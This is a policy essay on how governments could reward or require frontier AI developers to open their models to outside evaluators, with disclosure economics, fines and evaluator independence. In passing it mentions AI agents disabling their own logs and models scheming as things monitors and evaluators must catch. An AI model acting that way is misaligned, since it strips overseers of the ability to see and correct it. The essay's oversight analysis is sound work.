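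### Requiring access without a reward

Nobody pays restaurants to let in health inspectors. By the same reasoning, companies that create catastrophic risks should accept outside evaluation as an ordinary part of doing business. Requiring evaluation would also reach developers that no reward would persuade, who may have the most to hide.

California legislators have repeatedly tried and failed to require audits of AI developers. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits with access to any material reasonably necessary, and several other bills lost similar provisions. Trade associations argued that AI auditors had no common standards, credentials or professional discipline, and that the field was "virtually non-existent". This was a fair objection to requiring audits immediately in 2025, but California's new laws are meant to supply what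 the associations said was missing.

Illinois went further in May 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The state receives the report on request, and the public gets a summary. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed the law and its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework might pass easily. By July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were listing SB 315 among the state laws their bill was meant to displace.

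OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, although it offered them no reward. Anthropic's own proposal for a national law would require developers to let an evaluator see their unredacted risk reports and test their most capable models, and to give reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator could publish its conclusions with few restrictions. Anthropic already gives METR more access than this, which suggests that a legal requirement would mainly bring other developers up to a minimum, and that the deepest access would still depend on cooperation.

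A reluctant company can comply with a requirement but interpret words such as "reasonably necessary" as narrowly as possible. Apollo and OpenAI similarly came to disagree over what their agreement covered. A reward might be justified for access beyond the minimum, but it is hard to justify for the minimum when two of the leading developers have accepted it without one.

No government has tried most of these options on frontier developers, so any comparison of them is a matter of judgement.

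| Option | Strength of pull | Public cost | Hold over unwilling developers | Depth of access obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for professional errors (RISE Act) | Moderate | Injured clients bear losses | None | Published documents |
| Legal defence for certified models (SB 813 in 2025) | Strong; weak in the final law | Injured people bear losses | None | Risks and incidents, to a certifier |
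| Relief from state laws | Strong | States lose power to add safeguards | Strong only if federal duties are | Documents under Ball's draft; unredacted records under the FRONTIER Act |
| Broad copyright protection | Very strong for those with unlicensed data | Authors lose claims | None | Training data |
| Permission to deploy | Very strong | High: a skilled regulator and slower releases | Strong over release, weaker over internal use | Potentially all internals, from before training |
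| Faster review | Strong where approval exists | Moderate: more reviewers | None | Checkpoints and training records |
| Government contracts | Moderate | Low, unless vendors withdraw | None over those that don't sell to government | Whatever the contract specifies |
| Insurance discounts | Weak | Low | None unless insurance is compulsory | Test results and safeguards |
| Competition-law clearance | Weak | Low if narrow | None | Shared warnings and incidents |
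| Lower penalties for self-reporting | Moderate if detection is likely | Lost fines | Weak | Particular incidents, often minor |
| Required access, no reward | Depends on penalties | Enforcement staff | Strong if enforced | The legal minimum |

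## Setting the reward, the checks and the penalties

A government that rewards developers for opening their models to evaluators must decide how large the reward should be and how to deal with a developer that accepts it but still hides something. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which sellers know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. The best-known result from this work suggests that the government might not need to offer a reward.

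### When silence is bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that if sellers can prove their claims at no cost, buyers treat silence as bad news and practically every seller discloses. *Module 13*, a set of lecture notes by Georgiadis, gives a simple version. The seller knows how good its product is and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot make a false claim. Competing buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

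Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth $100, $80, $60 or $40. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, $70. The seller of a $100 product would do better to prove its quality. Buyers would then expect a silent seller's product to be worth only $60, so the seller of an $80 product would disclose too. That would lower the average among silent sellers to $50, so the seller of a $60 product would also disclose. Only the seller of a $40 product would still be silent, and buyers would infer from the silence that the product was worth $40.

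Mowshowitz recounts a similar case in which OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on access, though OpenAI's actual terms fell short. But most of the theorem's assumptions don't hold for AI developers.

Disclosure is burdensome for developers, mainly because of the risk of leaks. If proving quality cost $25 in the example, the $100 seller would still disclose and keep $75. The $80 seller would keep only $55 by disclosing, but could get $60 by staying silent. No other seller would disclose, and buyers could no longer tell a fairly good product from a bad one. Likewise, a developer that refuses access may have a dangerous model or may only be afraid of theft.

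Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites Ronald Dye's 1985 result that sellers of bad products can hide among sellers who do not know the quality of their products. An AI developer can often say truthfully that it has not tested for a particular danger, and it may prefer not to find out.

The theorem also assumes that sellers cannot lie. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest level of assurance for audits that could rule out significant deception by the company, and they judge that nobody can yet do this.

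Finally, failing to disclose has to cost the developer money. A customer who wants help with programming may keep paying for a model that could help someone else attack a hospital's computers, because the customer does not bear that risk.

Disclosure can reduce a firm's profits even when it costs nothing to disclose. Hotz and Xiao show that better information sometimes makes customers more sensitive to price, so competing firms charge less. This is probably a minor worry for AI developers, though a developer that sells its models on a reputation for safety would lose an advantage if evaluators found its rivals' models equally safe. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review evidence from healthcare, education and finance and find that voluntary disclosure is often incomplete. A government that wants evaluators to see model internals will usually have to pay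 for access or require it.

### Three conditions for a workable bargain

A developer will join a voluntary scheme only if the reward exceeds what it expects to lose by taking part:

R > expected leak loss + expected cost of bad findings + staff and computing

R is the value of the reward to the developer.

Once it has joined, the developer may learn of something it would like to hide. It will be honest only if hiding costs more than it gains:

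chance of being caught × (F + R) > gain from hiding

F is the fine, and the developer also forfeits R. The gain here is avoiding the full cost of the bad finding, because by this stage the developer knows the problem exists.

The public, for its part, should offer the reward only if it gets enough in return:

value of what evaluators learn > cost of the protection

The cost of the reward includes higher prices for customers and lost sales for competitors. The value of the disclosure includes only what evaluators would not have learned without the reward.

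### An invented example

Suppose a developer is considering whether to give evaluators access to a new model's internals. The developer estimates a 0.2% chance of a serious leak, which would cost it $30 billion, and a 10% chance that evaluators will find something that costs it $2 billion in lost sales and delays. These figures are invented.

| Expected cost to the developer | Calculation | Amount |
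|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 0.2% of $30 billion | $60 million |
| Bad findings | 10% of $2 billion | $200 million |
| Staff and computing | – | $40 million |
| **Total** | | **$300 million** |

If protection from competitors is worth $50 million a month, the developer breaks even after six months and gains from anything longer.

Other developers might have the same costs but different chances of a bad finding.

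| Chance of a bad finding | Total expected cost | Months of protection needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | 2 |
| 10% | $300 million | 6 |
| 20% | $500 million | 10 |
| 30% | $700 million | 14 |
| 50% | $1.1 billion | 22 |

An offer of seven months would attract the developers with the least to hide and leave out those whose models most need examining, a problem economists call adverse selection. The government could raise the offer to a little over fourteen months, but it would then pay the 10% developer more than twice its costs. It also could not easily set a separate term for each developer, because only the developer has a good idea of its own risk, and each would have a reason to exaggerate it in private.

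Lengthening the term may not work. The table assumes that protection is worth the same every month. If the monthly value instead started at $50 million and fell by 19% a month, the rate in the earlier example of a model's sales, even permanent protection would be worth only about $260 million, too little to persuade the 10% developer. For six months of protection to be worth $300 million, the first month would have to be worth about $80 million.

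Most of the developer's cost comes from possible bad findings. A government that covers this cost is paying the company because its product may be dangerous, which is hard to justify. The law could instead require access, so that the riskiest developers could not opt out, and compensate developers only for leaks and the work of providing access. Every developer in the table would then need the same $100 million, or two months of protection worth $50 million a month.

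Suppose each dollar of protection costs everyone else $1.20, so that six months of protection costs $360 million. Suppose also that each bad finding prevents $5 billion of harm. If an evaluation has a 10% chance of producing such a finding, it is worth $500 million, and the public gains $140 million after the cost of six months' protection. If the chance is 30%, the evaluation is worth $1.5 billion and fourteen months of protection costs $840 million, so the public gains $660 million. The public therefore gains most from attracting the developers that are hardest to attract.

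However, if evaluators would have made three-quarters of these findings under existing voluntary arrangements, the reward adds only $125 million of value at the 10% developer, and six months of protection would not be worth its cost.

### Making concealment unprofitable

Now suppose the developer discovers a problem that would cost it $2 billion if evaluators found out, and that concealment is caught one time in four. Honesty is then the more profitable choice only if the fine F and the reward R together exceed $8 billion. Since R is $300 million, F must be more than $7.7 billion. Without a fine, forfeiting the reward would cost the developer only $75 million on average, far too little to deter concealment.

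This calculation assumes that the developer keeps the $2 billion even if it is caught, for instance because it is caught only after the model has earned most of its money. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which concerns AI agents that report to an overseer, uses a similar condition in which a cheat that is caught also loses what it stood to gain. If the developer would lose the $2 billion as well, the fine need only exceed $5.7 billion.

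Existing and proposed penalties are far below either figure for most companies. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would reach $7.7 billion only for a company with annual turnover of about $257 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million per violation per day, a single violation would have to continue for 21 years to reach the same amount.

Better detection would help a great deal.

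| Chance that concealment is caught | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | $7.7 billion |
| 1 in 2 | $3.7 billion |
| 3 in 4 | $2.4 billion |
| 9 in 10 | $1.9 billion |

These fines are still enormous, so the government should also reduce what developers lose by being honest. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours for companies that report risks, because companies without legal protection may have strong reasons to hide what they know. A developer could also get time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. If such measures cut the cost of a bad finding from $2 billion to $500 million, the 10% developer would join for three months of protection instead of six, and the fine could fall to about $1.85 billion even at a detection rate of one in four. Immunity from lawsuits would shift some of the cost to injured people, so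 giving developers time for repairs seems better, as long as the delay is short and the regulator learns of the problem at once.

Weak penalties can also attract dishonest developers while honest ones stay out. At six months of protection, an honest developer with a 30% chance of a bad finding stays out because its expected cost of taking part is $700 million, more than the $300 million reward. Suppose the same developer instead plans to hide any problem, and there is no fine. It still pays $100 million for leaks and work. It has a 7.5% chance of having a problem and being caught, in which case it loses $2 billion from the exposure as well as the reward. Its total expected cost is $272.5 million, so joining is profitable.

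### What the terms should say

The evaluator should begin with a written request, like the FDA's requests for studies in children. The request should list the models, checkpoints, records and staff the evaluator needs, and set deadlines. A public agency should approve it, and only that agency should be able to narrow it later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, lists seven matters that such an arrangement has to settle: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure, and escalation if the evaluator finds something serious.

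Apollo Research proposes to organise embedded evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. This would make it easier for the evaluator to write a request. If a developer claims that its monitoring would catch an agent disabling its own logs, the evaluator can ask for the monitoring system, past alerts and permission to stage an attempt. But a developer could leave out claims it cannot support, so the agency should specify some claims that every developer has to address.

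As with paediatric exclusivity, the developer should get its reward for fulfilling the request, whatever the evaluator finds. The evaluator's fee should not depend on its conclusions either. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, includes this condition.

#### Complete files

Proving that the files are complete is the hardest part, because an evaluator cannot easily tell when a record is missing. The developer could supply an inventory of its training runs, tests and incidents, signed by a senior executive who would be personally liable for deliberate omissions. The evaluator could then check the inventory against records that are harder to falsify. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power. If the listed training runs account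 for only 92% of the computing used for training, the evaluator can ask which runs used the rest.

Private conversations with staff and cryptographic fingerprints would provide further checks. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it stops matching if anyone alters the file. A developer could send the agency a fingerprint of each new record, and the evaluator could later use it to confirm that nobody had edited the record. None of these checks would expose a record that the developer kept out of every system from the start, but together they might raise the detection rate well above one in four.

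#### Access in stages

The European Medicines Agency lets people who create a simple account read clinical documents on screen, and lets those who prove their identity download them. In *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy* (European Journal of Law and Technology, 2021), Spina Alì and Yu propose adapting these rules to create similar levels of access to the files that AI developers submit for approval under European law. They would also let reviewers who do not need a complete dataset work with random samples.

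Samples reduce the damage from a leak and are good enough for estimating common faults, but they are much worse at finding rare ones. If a model learns something dangerous from one training document in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents will include none of those documents about 90% of the time. An evaluator should therefore start with inventories and samples, but have the right to inspect, on the developer's own machines, everything behind a suspicious result.

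Spina Alì and Yu wrote about a draft of the AI Act and were thinking of systems such as those that screen job applicants. Letting any registered member of the public examine a frontier model's files would be reckless, so the levels could separate evaluators from the wider audience. The participants in the risk-modelling workshop similarly supported sharing general insights widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

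#### Redaction and publication

A developer that wants information kept out of a published report should have to object to the information's release, as drug companies do at the European Medicines Agency. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. "Intellectual property" is still a broad category for a company whose main assets are trade secrets, so someone other than the developer should decide disputed cases. The evaluator should also keep the right to say how redactions affect its conclusions, as Apollo already can at OpenAI.

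Spina Alì and Yu also consider delaying publication, perhaps by a year, to give a developer time to register its technology elsewhere and build on it. This would suit training methods, but many models are in use for less than a year, so safety findings would often come too late to help. GovAI recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. Evaluators could combine the two ideas by publishing their findings quarterly and withholding sensitive technical details for longer.

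The same article suggests a small reward that would cost the public almost nothing. When a developer registers an AI system, courts could presume, unless someone proved otherwise, that it owns the copyright in the algorithm and had the technology on the date of registration. Since copyright probably doesn't cover a model's weights, the presumption of ownership would be worth little to a frontier developer. The presumption about the date might help it in a dispute over copying, but hardly enough to offset $300 million in expected costs.

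### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A company that chooses its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, and an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the environmental regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

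When independent technicians repeated the auditors' measurements, they found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a plant as meeting the standard. This happened even though the existing rules limited an auditor to three years in a row with the same plant, and an auditor could lose its licence for false reports. Plants typically paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

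The researchers assigned half of 473 plants at random to a new system. It made four changes:

- the plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- technicians made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. The plants also reduced their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. Many of these auditors also worked for other plants under the old rules and reported less truthfully there, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. However, Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed.

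An AI scheme could copy the central pool, funded by a levy on developers, and let the agency assign evaluators. Random assignment would be harder, since only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and some specialise in particular risks. Rechecking would work for tasks such as rerunning a test or counting missing transcripts, but less well for judging whether a model is scheming, where two competent evaluators may honestly disagree. Linking pay to agreement with a second evaluator could then discourage evaluators from reporting unusual but correct conclusions.

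Current safeguards rely more on evaluators' own rules. According to its published norms, Apollo Research charges its clients market rates, never accepts a fee that depends on the result, and removes staff from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules are sensible, but a developer can still hire a different evaluator next time.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, for similar gaps. The standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors to an evaluator may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, so refusing payment from developers does not guarantee independence. Disclosure rules also cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope that the developer will invite it back.

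Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI in the middle of its pilot, and METR has rejected some of Anthropic's conclusions, so Bak-Coleman goes too far in describing the evaluations as clearly captured. But the gaps are real, and evaluators need secure funding and a right to return so that their independence doesn't rest on courage. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between developers and evaluators in either direction, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and a body that audits the auditors. If an agency assigned the evaluator, the evaluator would also no longer depend on the developer for its next invitation.

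### A refusal, a partial disclosure and a leak

If a developer declines the request because of the risk of theft, the agency should offer a safer arrangement, such as examining an old training run on the developer's premises, since the risk may be genuine. If the developer refuses that too, it gets no reward and the agency publishes the refusal. The public then has better grounds to suspect that the developer fears the findings. Customers may still not care, so the agency would need the power to compel access to the most capable models.

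A developer might also sign up, discover a serious problem, and then withdraw. In the example, it would give up $300 million to protect $2 billion. The terms should therefore let the evaluator report everything it learned before the withdrawal, and treat withdrawal after a fixed date as concealment. Because withdrawal is always visible, a fine of more than $1.7 billion would be enough to deter it in this example, even if the developer kept the problem secret.

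Partial disclosure is likely to be more common. A developer might hand over nine of ten training runs and describe the last as irrelevant. If the scheme paid in proportion to what was disclosed, withholding that run would cost the developer only $30 million. The scheme should instead pay nothing until the developer has fulfilled the whole request. The evaluator would notice the gap in the computing records and ask for the missing run. The developer would then have perhaps ten days to supply it, because honest mistakes are common in large archives. If the developer insisted that the run was irrelevant, the agency could appoint a technical expert to inspect it and decide. The developer would face forfeiture and a fine only if it lost that decision and still refused to hand over the run.

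The terms protect least well against a leak. Spina Alì and Yu suggest that people who receive confidential files could put down deposits or performance bonds and face fines if they break their promises. A $5 million bond would give a non-profit evaluator a strong reason to be careful, but it would cover only one six-thousandth of a $30 billion loss. Apollo's practice of showing sensitive information to as few people as possible would help more. The government could insure the developer against the remaining risk, at an expected cost of $60 million per assessment, and reduce the reward by the same amount. But it would have to limit the payout, or the developer would have less reason to protect its own systems.

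It may also be unclear who leaked the material. A developer's employees have access to the same files, and a developer that disliked an evaluation could blame the evaluator to end it. The agency should therefore suspend access only to the affected material while an outside investigator examines the access logs. The developer should keep its reward unless the leak was its own fault, and the evaluator should still be able to report what it has already found. If someone remembers a training method and takes it to a competitor, the logs may contain no evidence of the leak, and fines or bonds can't make the method secret again.
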